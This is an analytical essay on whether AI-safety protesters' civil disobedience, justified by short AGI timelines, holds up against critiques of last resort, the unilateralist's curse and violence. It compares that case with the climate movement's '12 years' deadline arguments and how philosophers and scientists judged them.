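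Critics also accuse lawbreaking minorities of "epistemic arrogance", or trusting their own judgement too much. A protester can answer that she isn't claiming to know better. She may respect people who put the risk at 1%, and ask only that the majority decide deliberately. The philosopher David Lefkowitz thinks citizens have a duty either to obey the law or to disobey it civilly, so on his view a civil protest doesn't reject the majority's authority.

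Anti-nuclear protesters are probably the closest precedent for AI protesters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin found their disobedience unjustifiable to the extent that it rested on judgements about policy instead of fundamental principles. Whether a new missile makes war more likely is much the same type of question as when AI will automate research, so he would presumably have objected to disobedience based on a forecast. A protester would have a stronger case under his test if she appealed to the principle that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement.

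The best answer to the argument from authority also rests on that principle. AI companies act on contested estimates too. When a company trains a more powerful model, it relies on its own judgement that the risk is acceptable, and everyone else suffers if it is wrong. Morgan quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified in Kaufmyn's defence, accusing governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Waldron and Singer give authority to votes, and Congress has not voted to accept this risk.

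Even a majority vote could impose the risk of extinction on people who dissented. If the dissenters won a pause, citizens who think the danger is slight would also lose something, since the pause might delay useful medicines. But unlike extinction, a pause is reversible, because a legislature can end it if it turns out to be unnecessary.

Protesters add that if they have to wait until most people agree about the danger, the forecast date may pass first. This is a good reply to anyone who demands consensus, but Singer and Waldron expect people to vote while they still disagree, as legislatures do all the time. A protester can therefore respect their argument by demanding that Congress take up the question. A nationwide protest did this lawfully in October 2026, calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to introduce more regulation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’*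 (2026).

### Other movements with deadlines

Critics also argue that if a protester may skip lawful steps because she sincerely believes that time is short, then so may anyone with an equally sincere belief. Sincerity is an easy standard to meet, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it in the definition of civil disobedience but allows that the person may be mistaken or even somewhat unreasonable.

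Guido Reichstadter's career shows how easily the reasoning moves between causes. In April 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks over climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion decision. In a video from the bridge, he recommended civil resistance as the way to get "the radical change we need in the shortest time necessary". Three years later he was protesting outside Anthropic. He may be right about all three causes, but someone could make the same argument for a cause he hates.

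In January 2021, anti-vaccine protesters blocked the entrance to the mass vaccination site at Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles, and the site closed for about an hour. Someone who believes a vaccine will maim thousands of people this month fears a grave harm, and fears it much sooner than any AI forecast predicts one. In the late 1980s, the American group Operation Rescue blockaded abortion clinics, and police made tens of thousands of arrests. Its members believed that each morning's appointments would kill children. Most people who sympathise with Stop AI would not want to excuse either group.

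The usual answer is to require public evidence, which people outside the protester's movement can examine and which would worry a fair-minded person who doesn't already agree with her. This standard demands less than consensus but a lot more than sincerity. The vaccine protesters fail it because trials had tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers. AI protesters do better because they can point to METR's findings, the testimony of researchers such as Russell and the companies' own warnings. But this evidence supports the claim that AI may be dangerous more firmly than it supports any particular date, and a protester needs the date to justify skipping lawful steps.

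The requirement does not work for abortion. Nobody disputes that an appointment at ten o'clock will end a pregnancy that morning. The disagreement is about whether this is a grave wrong, and no trial or forecast can settle it. On timing alone, the clinic blockaders had far better evidence than AI protesters have. They could also say that lawful means had failed, since their movement had lobbied and litigated for some fifteen years.

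So the ordinary last-resort requirement would not have stopped Operation Rescue either. That weakens the objection that urgency lets such causes pass the test, because a patient movement could have met the requirement anyway. People who think the clinic blockades were wrong need a different reason, and a good one is that the blockaders kept particular women from medical care. Rawls thought any interference with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the civil character of a protest. An engineer who can't get into her office loses a morning's work, a much smaller intrusion, although Stop AI would come closer to Operation Rescue if it kept the building shut.

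Part of the objection still holds even if everyone adopts the evidence requirement. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt points out that when officials correctly excuse a justified breach of the law, other people may feel freer to commit similar breaches that are unjustified. Activists who announce that urgency excuses them should expect others to make the same claim without regard to the evidence.

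### The most alarmed group acts first

If each group acts once it estimates that time has run out, the group with the shortest timeline will act first, however unusual its estimate is. This is an instance of the unilateralist's curse, which an opponent of blockades raised in the forum debate about direct action. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) adapted the idea from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. The first group to act may likewise be the one that most overestimates the urgency.

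Suppose that N groups each have a probability p of wrongly judging that time is up, and that they make their mistakes independently. The chance that all of them avoid the mistake is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

chance that at least one group acts wrongly = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 20 careful groups each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To bring the chance for the whole movement down to 5%, each group would have to make the mistake only about once in 390 times.

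Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to lift the curse. People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. They can also defer to existing laws and customs, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A more demanding remedy is for each person to work out what she should believe if she turns out to be the only one in favour.

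An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that time is up, and that a group will conclude that it is 60% of the time if this is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A group that reaches this conclusion should be 75% confident in it. If it learns that an equally well-informed group independently reached the opposite conclusion, its confidence should fall to 56%. After a second such group, it should fall to 35%.

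However, a group that doesn't blockade anything may still share the blockaders' AI timelines. PauseAI's members promise to obey the law whatever they expect from AI. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates feel and their openness to drastic measures. A group that wants to learn from others would have to ask them for their forecasts, because they could have several reasons for not joining a blockade.

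The groups read the same few forecasts, so their errors are correlated. If they shared every error, the chance of at least one group acting wrongly would be only 5%, but if one did, all twenty would.

Protesters can answer more directly that the curse applies when one actor can cause the outcome alone. Two of the paper's examples are a scientist who publishes a dangerous discovery and a country that could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles. A single sit-in does not stop AI. Protesters have to persuade other people, who can refuse if the protesters have misjudged the situation. The table shows what happens if a wrong judgement has serious effects only when at least three groups make it.

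| Independent groups, each with a 5% chance of error | At least one acts wrongly | At least three act wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% |

For 20 groups, the need for two allies cuts the risk from 64% to 7.5%. This protection weakens as the movement grows, unless the number of groups needed to have an effect also grows.

The answer also covers only what protesters hope to achieve. One group acting alone can damage the movement's reputation, even if a sit-in needs many allies to do any good. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was on her way to lobby in Washington in April 2026 when someone attacked Sam Altman's home. She told Goldman that she faced questions about the attack when she landed and felt that people were using it to smear her group. A firebomb is far worse than a sit-in and presumably hurts a movement's reputation far more.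 Still, the attack hurt PauseAI US even though neither it nor anyone else in the movement had agreed to it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history poses a problem for their argument. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them, and many people are glad he leaked them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against the paper. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won if the vote had included outsiders. AI protesters could similarly ask for a vote that includes everyone AI might harm, which would mean the whole public. They would then need better evidence of what the public wants than one poll about superintelligence.

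The curse is a greater problem for the companies than for protesters. A single developer can build a dangerous system even if every other developer judges it too risky, and a single developer that refuses to join a pause can undermine it. Anyone who argues that protesters should defer to the group has at least as much reason to argue that the companies should.

### What keeps protest non-violent

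Some critics worry that urgency could also excuse violence. A protester might decide that lobbying is too slow and move on to civil disobedience. If the sit-ins have changed nothing a year later and the deadline is closer, she could decide by the same reasoning that non-violent disobedience is too slow.

Stop AI faced this worry in November 2025, when Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall. According to a group statement that accompanied a WIRED report, the dispute was over access to the group's money. Hall said Kirchner was also exasperated by the movement's slow progress. On 21 November, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. People who called the police said Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company's offices, though Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. The group expelled him, alerted the police and warned the security teams of the major AI companies.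 When Kaufmyn's trial began months later, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner.

City Journal argued that groups like Stop AI give people already drawn to violence a moral rationale, though it credited Stop AI with alerting the police. Stop AI said in April 2026 that its current leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements".

The case is weak evidence that a looser view of last resort leads to violence. Kirchner's friends describe a man under severe strain who feared that AI would kill his sister, and his exact reasons are unknown. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted on the chat server of PauseAI, which doesn't permit lawbreaking, and one of his messages there said, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether talk of violence would get him banned. The group said it told him yes,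 and he stopped posting there. If anything links the two men, it is the belief that almost no time is left, and people can hold that belief in a group that never breaks the law.

In principle, the requirements of last resort and non-violence rest on different reasons. The last-resort requirement exists because lawful steps might work and because other citizens deserve a say. A near deadline weakens the first reason. The main reason not to attack a researcher is that she has a right not to be attacked, and that right is just as strong when a deadline is near.

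Protesters also have practical reasons to avoid violence. The political theorist Karuna Mantena argues that Gandhi and King rejected it largely because they thought it futile and likely to backfire politically. Violence also makes a protest harder to understand as an appeal to conscience. But these reasons depend on predictions, and someone convinced that violence would work and that nothing else would work in time might set them aside. A group that relies on these reasons alone has therefore not fully answered the critics.

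Protesters make their case harder to defend when they borrow arguments from self-defence, because self-defence can permit violence. The hostage who fights his way out before the day of his execution is allowed to hurt his kidnapper. If AI companies have put "a gun to all of our heads", as the AI researcher David Krueger said outside Kaufmyn's trial, some listeners will conclude that force against those companies is justified. Krueger himself called for non-violent action. The comparison also fails because disabling a kidnapper ends the threat, while injuring an engineer would leave her company, its rivals and their computers in place, and would probably turn the public against the protesters. A protester can use the hostage example to argue that she need not wait until the danger is immediate, but she should say plainly that she doesn't think it justifies force.

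Groups also need practical safeguards, because political theory may not restrain a frightened member. Besides asking volunteers for a pledge, PauseAI US checks protest signs for imagery such as blood and assigns someone to keep the pavement clear. Stop AI has taken advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, on building a healthier internal culture. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks organised protest is itself a safeguard because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, the extremism researcher, offers some support for this view, noting that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

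### A small chance of early arrival

Some critics wrongly treat disagreement among experts as a reason to do nothing until it is resolved. If half the experts give AI a 2% chance of arriving early and the other half give it 30%, someone who trusts both halves equally should estimate 16%. Engineers would close a bridge with a 16% chance of collapsing this year without first agreeing on the most likely date of collapse. The chance that AI comes early matters much more here than the median forecast, and it can be substantial even for someone who expects to wait until 2040.

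But uncertainty also increases the value of learning more before acting. Suppose a group thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI will arrive early. On whatever scale the group prefers, a blockade now would do 40 points of good if the AI arrives early and 5 points of harm if it arrives late, because the group would lose allies it needed later. The expected value of acting now is 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 5, or −0.5 points, which is slightly worse than doing nothing.

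Now suppose that an independent report in three months will show whether the AI will arrive early, and that waiting for it reduces the good a blockade can do from 40 points to 36. If the group waits, and acts only if the report finds that the AI will arrive early, it can expect 0.1 × 36, or 3.6 points. Reports are seldom so clear, but even if this one were right only four times out of five, waiting would be worth about 2 points. The group should act at once only if it already puts the chance of early arrival above about 26% with a report of that quality, or 56% with a perfect one.

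These numbers are invented, and a larger benefit from acting early would lower both thresholds. But they show why a 10% chance can justify a lot of effort without justifying an immediate blockade. The group can also spend the three months on lawful steps.

The calculation assumes that the report will exist and that people can read it. METR's November report changed Eli Lifland's forecast by about three years, so a few months can bring a lot of information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A protester who gives early arrival a 10% chance therefore has a strong reason to demand disclosure, which a legislature or a company could grant much sooner than a ban. A company that withholds the evidence has little standing to ask her to wait for it.

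### Positions in between

A protester can take these objections seriously without giving up disobedience. The simplest compromise is to shorten the lawful attempt. She chooses a few requests, sends them to people who could grant them, and sets a deadline for an answer. The deadline should depend on how long the recipient reasonably needs. An AI company can answer a letter in two weeks, while a congressional committee may need a few months to arrange a hearing. If she bases the deadline on her forecast instead, the most frightened group will once again allow the least time.

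A protester may treat lawful steps as a formality. She can guard against this by saying beforehand what answer would make her call off the protest. In his 2025 hunger strike, Reichstadter asked for a meeting with Dario Amodei, which Anthropic could easily have granted. He also asked for an end to AI development, which the company was never going to grant in a month. The public would learn something about the company from a refusal to meet, but very little from a refusal to end development.

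Protesters could also pursue lawful and unlawful action at the same time. This avoids the harm that waiting might cause, but it changes the last-resort requirement, because disobedience no longer has to come last. It also does less to satisfy people who object on grounds of authority, since they want the majority to have a chance to respond before anyone breaks the law.

Stop AI turned to lobbying rather late. After her conviction, Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its attention from company executives to San Francisco's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She hopes to win over the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she has known for years. A city board cannot ban AGI, but it might pass a resolution or hold a hearing, and the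 group could have asked for either without anyone being arrested first.

Different groups can also divide the work. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the AI safety movement has historically worked mostly behind the scenes. That leaves room for both lawful street protest and disobedience, provided that legislators can tell the groups apart. PauseAI US tries to make the distinction clear, saying it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding.

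Under a graded standard of evidence, a protester would need stronger evidence for more intrusive actions. To sit in a lobby until the police arrive, she might need only a reasonable case that the danger is real and that officials are neglecting it. To stop people working for weeks, she would also need strong evidence of when the danger will arrive. Legality is a poor guide to how intrusive an action is. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that a lawful strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor vandalism. The February 2025 blockade was also more intrusive than the word "sit-in" suggests, because a chained and padlocked door can endanger people trying to escape a fire. The protesters could have sat in front of an unlocked door and run the same risk of arrest.

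This standard handles the comparison with other movements better than a fixed rule does. It requires strong justification for blockading a clinic, which interferes with medical care, and rather little for staying too long in a lobby. But each protester judges the strength of her own evidence, and she is likely to underestimate how much she intrudes on people she thinks are endangering the world.

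Triggers deal with part of that problem. A group announces in advance that it will act if a specified event happens, rather than acting on a forecast that time is nearly up. For example, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would not resume training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. A group could promise a sit-in if the company resumed without letting independent evaluators examine those safeguards. Another group might promise to act if Congress adjourns without giving the Casar and Sanders bill a hearing. King's campaign in Birmingham roughly followed this pattern. The organisers turned to direct action after the city's merchants broke a promise that anyone could check by looking in their shop windows.

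People with very different timelines can agree on what should trigger a protest. A member who expects superhuman AI next year and one who expects it in 2045 may both think that a broken safety promise deserves one. Outsiders can verify that the promise was broken, and the company can avoid the protest by keeping it. Triggers also help with the unilateralist's curse if several groups vote on the list beforehand. Bostrom and colleagues describe a precedent from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the moratorium until the Asilomar conference the following February.

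A badly chosen trigger may come too late. If a group waits until an AI system has clearly escaped human control, a sit-in will be useless. The group should pick earlier events, such as a missed deadline for publishing a safety report, and accept that some will be false alarms. Companies may also conceal a trigger event or dispute whether it has happened.

The list can also include reasons to stop. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and a group that trusts that prediction could say now what it will do if powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of that spring. It might return to lawful protest for a year, or publish a revised forecast and explain what it got wrong. Either commitment would be very little burden to the group if its timeline is right.

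## How the climate movement's closing-window argument has been judged

Climate activists have already broken the law because of a deadline. From 2018, many of them argued that little time was left to prevent disaster, and they often named a year. Some of those years have passed, and philosophers and climate scientists have had time to judge the argument.

### Where "12 years" came from

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, a report on what would happen if the world warmed by that much above its pre-industrial temperature. Two of the report's conclusions could have produced the slogan. *Global Warming of 1.5°C* forecast that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It also found that in model pathways that keep warming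 to about 1.5°C, net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050.

Newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to avoid a catastrophe. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) trace the number to the forecast range of 2030 to 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away in 2018. The headlines gave only the lower figure. The climate scientist Scott Denning instead traces the number to the pathways. In Inside Climate News' *What Does ’12 Years to Act on Climate Change’ (Now 11 Years)*, he says people shortened the modelling to "emissions have to fall by half in a decade" and then to "12 years left".

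Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the IPCC report, thought both readings were misleading. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019), Allen explained that the best estimate was that warming had just passed 1°C and was rising by a little over 0.2°C a decade, which would take it to 1.5°C around 2040. But warming might already have reached 1.2°C and be rising by 0.25°C a decade, in which case the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years. So 2030 was possible but not the most likely date. Allen didn't expect anything sudden in 2030 either. He thought another quarter of a degree, roughly what the world had gained since the 1990s, would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike from school.

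To halve emissions by 2030, as the pathways required, governments had to start cutting at once rather than at any time in the next 12 years. Even then, the chance of staying below 1.5°C would be between one in two and two in three. The schedule also depends on the target. In the IPCC's pathways for staying below 2°C, emissions fall by only about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070, twenty years later than in the 1.5°C pathways.

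### How activists used the date

Extinction Rebellion launched in Britain in the same month as the report. The philosopher Rupert Read, who was one of its strategists and spokespeople, writes in *Emergency action* that it wanted rich countries such as Britain to reach zero carbon by 2025. In the IPCC's pathways, the world as a whole reaches net zero 25 years later, so the group did not take its date from them.

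Its co-founder Roger Hallam opened a pamphlet by declaring that humanity had run out of time. In *Disobedience*, the political theorist Erin Pineda reports that Hallam expected a regime to collapse or give way after a couple of weeks of mass protest, based on the 3.5% threshold that Stop AI later borrowed. The Swedish writer Andreas Malm, who wrote *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, thought this faith in non-violence was unwarranted and called for sabotage as well. But he agreed with Hallam about the urgency, arguing that the climate movement could not wait as earlier movements could.

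Later groups had even less time. Just Stop Oil, which blocked British roads from 2022 to stop new oil and gas licences, often quoted Sir David King, a former government chief scientist. King had said in 2021 that the next three to four years would determine the future of humanity. Members of the German group Last Generation chose the name because they saw themselves as the last people able to stop the climate from passing irreversible tipping points.

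These activists gave two reasons for calling disruptive protest a last resort. They said that lawful politics had already failed, since governments had met at a UN climate conference nearly every year since 1995 while emissions kept rising. They also said that no time remained to try it again. Scientists directed most of their criticism at the claim about time, which is the only one of the two that depends on a date.

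### The scientists' case against deadlines

Asayama wrote with four co-authors, including the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme, who has long criticized the use of alarm to communicate climate science. They warn of a cry-wolf effect. The real harm is more likely to be intermittent, slow and gradual, so if people expect a sudden disaster in 2030 and the year passes quietly, they may stop believing climate scientists. The five also think countdowns appeal mainly to people who are already worried, and alienate others whose support any lasting policy will need.

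Their less obvious objection concerns how the clock works. Peak warming rises almost in a straight line with the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so each temperature limit has a carbon budget, and

years left = remaining carbon budget ÷ yearly emissions.

With 400 billion tonnes left, for example, and emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year, the clock starts at ten years. If emissions halve, it shows twenty. Politicians can also gain time without cutting emissions. They can let the temperature exceed the limit for a few decades and promise that someone will remove the carbon later, or they can cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Asayama and colleagues fear that a tight deadline makes these options more attractive, because people who are short of time tend to seek more of it without considering the consequences.

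They also worry that governments could use the language of emergency to justify authoritarian rule. That argument continues in Mittiga's *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), which replies to Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, who firmly oppose emergency powers for the climate. Mittiga considers climate change a genuine emergency but would respond with targeted activism and citizens' assemblies.

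Other scientists found the 2030 date useful. In UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*, Swain agrees that no "magical threshold" decides whether the planet stays habitable, but he values the target because it shows how much depends on the next decade. Climate scientist Michael Mann told Inside Climate News that the science behind 2030 was clear. In *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, a blog post replying to Asayama and colleagues, Dierickx (2019) adds that governments and movements had already organised themselves around a temperature target. Anyone who accepts that target and the carbon budget it implies can work out a date, so it seems odd to object only to the date.

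Carbon budgets also let both sides estimate the effects of delay. Allen calculates that each year without cuts leaves today's teenagers another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to clean up if they want to preserve coral reefs or Arctic ice. Removal costs £150 to £500 a tonne, so each year adds £6 trillion to £20 trillion to the bill. At the rate he gives, the planet also warms by about 0.02°C a year.

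Harm that mounts steadily is a reason to press harder every year, but it doesn't identify a year when lawful politics stops being worth trying. Allen, who supported the school strikes, called climate change "a festering injustice" and advised young people to get angry about that instead of focusing on the countdown. He pointed out that nobody had ended slavery by declaring an emergency.

### What the philosophers concluded

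Philosophers who defend climate disobedience mostly rely on the record of failure and seldom on the deadline. Bamford (2023), in *Can Climate Civil Disobedience be Justified?*, argues that climate change threatens people's basic rights, so states must make strenuous efforts to limit it and commit an injustice when they don't. Many of the victims are too young to vote, live abroad or have not been born, so activists may break the law on their behalf to make fellow citizens confront the issue.

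Bamford thinks the justification for disobedience has grown stronger with every year of inaction and is now strong enough. The closing-window argument justifies breaking the law because it is the last chance, so it no longer applies once that chance has gone. Bamford's argument has the advantage of applying for as long as governments do too little. But he also requires that disobedience can be expected to work, and he leaves open whether it can. A movement that had protested for years without effect would have a longer record of official inaction to point to, but a weaker claim that its methods work.

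Read also considers the right to disobey "basically settled", because conventional methods have failed and future generations can't vote. Writing in 2024, he asks whether people also have a duty to join in, as some of his former colleagues in Just Stop Oil believe. He answers that people have a duty to do whatever is most effective, and he no longer thinks disobedience is. He now considers the intuitive argument that desperate times require desperate tactics invalid. He cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which only 17% of British adults, and 21% of those aged 18 to 24, had a positive opinion of Just Stop Oil. Activists who claim to act in solidarity with the young therefore have little support from them.

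Read also notes that the research behind the 3.5% threshold compares non-violent campaigns with violent ones, and rarely with lawful, moderate action on a large scale, so an activist cannot use it to show that sit-ins work better than petitions. He still thinks that Extinction Rebellion and the school strikers opened the way for a moderate mass movement in 2019 by forcing a national conversation, so he does not return to the last-resort order of lawful steps first and disobedience later. If he is right, disobedience was most useful early on, when few people were listening, and became harmful once more people were.

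The Argentine philosopher Francisco García Gibson (2022) concedes more to the critics than Bamford or Read does, but reaches a more permissive conclusion. In *Cambio climático y desobediencia coercitiva*, he accepts that people have a duty not to influence democratic decisions illegally, at least by coercion. Persuasion is different because the people persuaded still decide for themselves. Extinction Rebellion describes its blockades as persuasion, but he points out that it had held at least ten disruptive actions in London alone. By then the public knew what the group thought, so the later blockades mainly made ignoring it more burdensome. The protesters' opponents can't use the same means, or reasonably believe they shouldn't, so they have less influence.

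Some theorists reply that such protests make democracy more equal by offsetting the power of the oil lobby. García Gibson doubts this, because most of the activists are middle or upper class, most European parliaments have green parties, and many voters disagree with the protesters. In *Undemocratic Climate Protests* (2021), he had already concluded that some protests are undemocratic but that this is "not a decisive objection". He argues that the duty not to interfere with a democratic decision lapses when the decision violates basic rights. His reasons are that food, water and shelter matter more than an equal say, and that deaths and climate damage are irreversible, while most bad laws can be repealed. He also considers the interference fairly mild, since in 2019 Extinction Rebellion was demanding that a citizens' assembly choose the policy and wasn't trying to impose one of its own.

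García Gibson accepts, for most disagreements, the objection that people are too fallible to override a vote whenever they believe it violates rights, but he makes an exception for climate change. Scientists agree almost unanimously that it is real, that people cause it and that continued emissions will probably kill or displace millions. Many of the citizens who vote against climate policy deny those facts. His exception would be much harder to defend without the scientific consensus. He also acknowledges that his assessment is incomplete, because it counts only the harm to democracy and leaves out other harms, such as lost trade and blocked roads.

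Christian Baatz, a philosopher at Kiel, accepts civil disobedience, including the blockades, but rejects most covert or violent resistance. In *Resistance against climate injustice beyond civil disobedience?*, published on Justice Everywhere, he argues that sabotage doesn't protect anyone from an imminent threat, because emissions fall through regulation and divestment, which both need public support. He adds that sabotage would probably drive supporters away and make it easier for opponents to treat activists as criminals. Nikolas Mattheis, another philosopher, replied in the comments that nobody can predict these effects very precisely, and that governments could use calls for caution to suppress protest. More recently, *Not just war* (2026) examined Malm's suggestion that the ethics of war might help with the climate crisis, and concluded that the dominant theory of just war cannot justify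 violent climate protest.

Hallam and Malm both wanted a method that would work at once, without years of organising. Pineda objects that campaigns against slavery, colonial rule and segregation took a long time and needed unions, parties, institutions and laws as well as disobedience. Asked whether a world on fire has time for politics, she answers that "there has to be, even if there is not". Activists with a two-year deadline may find that unhelpful, though she doesn't tell them to put off disobedience, only not to expect it to replace the slower work.

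### What became of the dates and the groups

The 2030 date was one of a series of deadlines. When the IPCC's report came out, The Spectator mocked it by listing earlier warnings from the conservation charity WWF in 2007 and the International Energy Agency in 2011. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, the former head of the UN's climate secretariat, and six other prominent figures gave the world three years, writing that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the day that deadline expired. In 2022, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief, the IPCC published new pathways in which emissions peak before 2025.

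| Announced | By | Date | What was meant to happen | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | International Energy Agency | 2016 | Emissions start to fall steeply | Missed |
| 2017 | Figueres and six others | 2020 | Emissions start to fall | Missed, apart from a brief fall in the pandemic |
| 2018 | Extinction Rebellion | 2025 | Rich countries reach zero carbon | Missed |
| 2018 | IPCC pathways for 1.5°C | 2030 | Carbon dioxide 45% below 2010 | Still above the 2010 level |
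| 2022 | IPCC pathways for 1.5°C | Before 2025 | Emissions peak | Missed |

2024 was also the first calendar year above 1.5°C. The IPCC's limit refers to an average over many years, so one hot year does not breach it, but Read and many others now think staying below it is impossible. As Allen expected, nothing in that year looked like the end of civilisation. As he also argued, missing the target does not make further emissions cuts pointless, because each additional half a degree does more damage.

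The cry-wolf effect is harder to confirm. In May 2026, after researchers revised their worst-case scenario, Donald Trump announced that the UN's climate experts had admitted being wrong, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*. But he was attacking a scenario, not a missed deadline, and The Spectator scorned the 2030 date on the day it appeared. People who already distrusted climate science did not need a failed deadline to dismiss its warnings.

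There is better evidence that people misunderstand deadlines. The ASEAN Post's *Climate Change* reported that many readers took "before 2025" to mean that emissions could safely rise for three more years, and that scientists had to explain that emissions needed to fall immediately. The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, describes a survey in which both members of Parliament and the public thought emissions could peak later than the IPCC's pathways allowed. A deadline does little to hurry legislators if they remember it as later than it is. Even diplomats had trouble with the 2030 figure. During the 2021 climate summit, Allen (2021), in *“1.5 °C by 2100” in the draft decision text*, objected to how negotiators were using the 45% cut and to the claim that the IPCC's report supported their wording.

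The groups have mostly given up their old tactics. Extinction Rebellion peaked, according to Read, in October 2019, when a few members stopped a commuter train at Canning Town, in a poor part of London. In December 2022 the group moved away from disrupting the public. Insulate Britain, which had blocked motorways, disappeared. In early 2024 Last Generation stopped gluing its members to roads, and a year later it relaunched as New Generation. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its direct action.

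Just Stop Oil claimed victory when it ended its campaign, because the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. A few months before that election, Read had written that the group had "lost the war" and was doing more harm than good, since Labour would not cancel the licences the Conservatives were handing out. Both accounts describe the policy accurately but don't show what the road blockades contributed to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the movement's radical flank is much smaller than headlines suggest, but might grow if governments continue to do too little.

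### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI protesters have no equivalent of the IPCC, and this hurts them more than any other difference between them and climate protesters. The IPCC's summaries, which governments approve, give a range and a level of confidence for each main finding. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest equivalent in AI, but it describes experts' disagreement about the pace of progress and does not settle on a date. García Gibson's exception for climate change requires near-unanimity among experts about the facts, and AI forecasters disagree by decades. Nobody can correct the slogan "AGI by 2027" with the authority that climate scientists had to correct "12 years", since they could point to a text they had written themselves.

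Bamford's reply about uncertainty is also hard to apply to AI. He can say the effects look serious across the whole range of climate predictions. Predictions for AI range from extinction to cures for major diseases, and some experts expect nothing drastic for decades.

An AI protester may have a stronger case for a deadline than a climate activist. Asayama and colleagues object to deadlines largely because the climate has no cliff edge. AI would have one if systems that improve themselves could slip out of human control within months. There would then be a last date for effective action, whereas a climate activist who misses a deadline can still do some good by preventing the next half a degree of warming. But the AI protester cannot show that the edge exists. A climate activist can say how many tonnes of emissions a year of waiting would add and how much money it would cost, while an AI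 protester can offer only a probability that the system arrives during that year, and that probability changes with each new forecast.

Failed dates would also hurt an AI protester more than a climate activist. When 2025 passed, climate activists could still point to rising temperatures and record emissions. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, someone who broke the law because of that date will have much less to point to. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so people can only see such predictions fail, and a run of failures is weaker evidence against the next one than it appears. This reasoning may be sound, but it will probably not persuade a public that has already heard several dates.

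The climate movement has a much stronger record of lawful effort than the AI protest movement. Governments had held more than twenty UN climate conferences before Extinction Rebellion blocked its first bridge. PauseAI began in 2023, and within three years California and New York had both passed laws on advanced AI, so legislators have not been apathetic. An AI protester can answer that if she is right about the date, she never had time to build such a record. This is true, but her case then depends entirely on the forecast. Climate activists could give up their dates and still use Bamford and Read's arguments for a right to disobey. Without her forecast, an AI protester has to show that legislators have refused to listen, and so far she has only a few years of evidence.

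Baatz's case against the oil industry includes its campaign of disinformation about climate change. AI developers have done nearly the opposite and publicised the danger themselves, so a protester doesn't have to overcome organised denial before people will discuss the risk. But a company that admits a danger is also more likely to be persuaded by lawful means, which weakens the protester's claim that disruption is a last resort.

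AI companies can also stop much faster than a country can cut its emissions, as their pauses in 2026 showed. The IPCC wrote that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require changes to energy, land, transport and buildings on an unprecedented scale, and no government could have met Extinction Rebellion's 2025 target after a few weeks of protest. Someone with a short deadline can therefore make a more realistic demand of an AI company than climate activists could make of Britain, provided the company's rivals stop too.

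Baatz agrees with the philosopher Simon Caney that victims may resist an injustice even when they have little hope of success, while people who act for others must pay close attention to whether their actions help. He thinks most European climate activists are acting for others, and that expecting harm in thirty years is very different from living under colonial rule. An AI protester who expects to die within five years could say that she is defending herself. But if she is right, her neighbours and the engineers whose door she blocks are in as much danger as she is. By Baatz's reasoning, even victims have to consider how their resistance affects other victims, so she would still need to show that the blockade makes those people safer.

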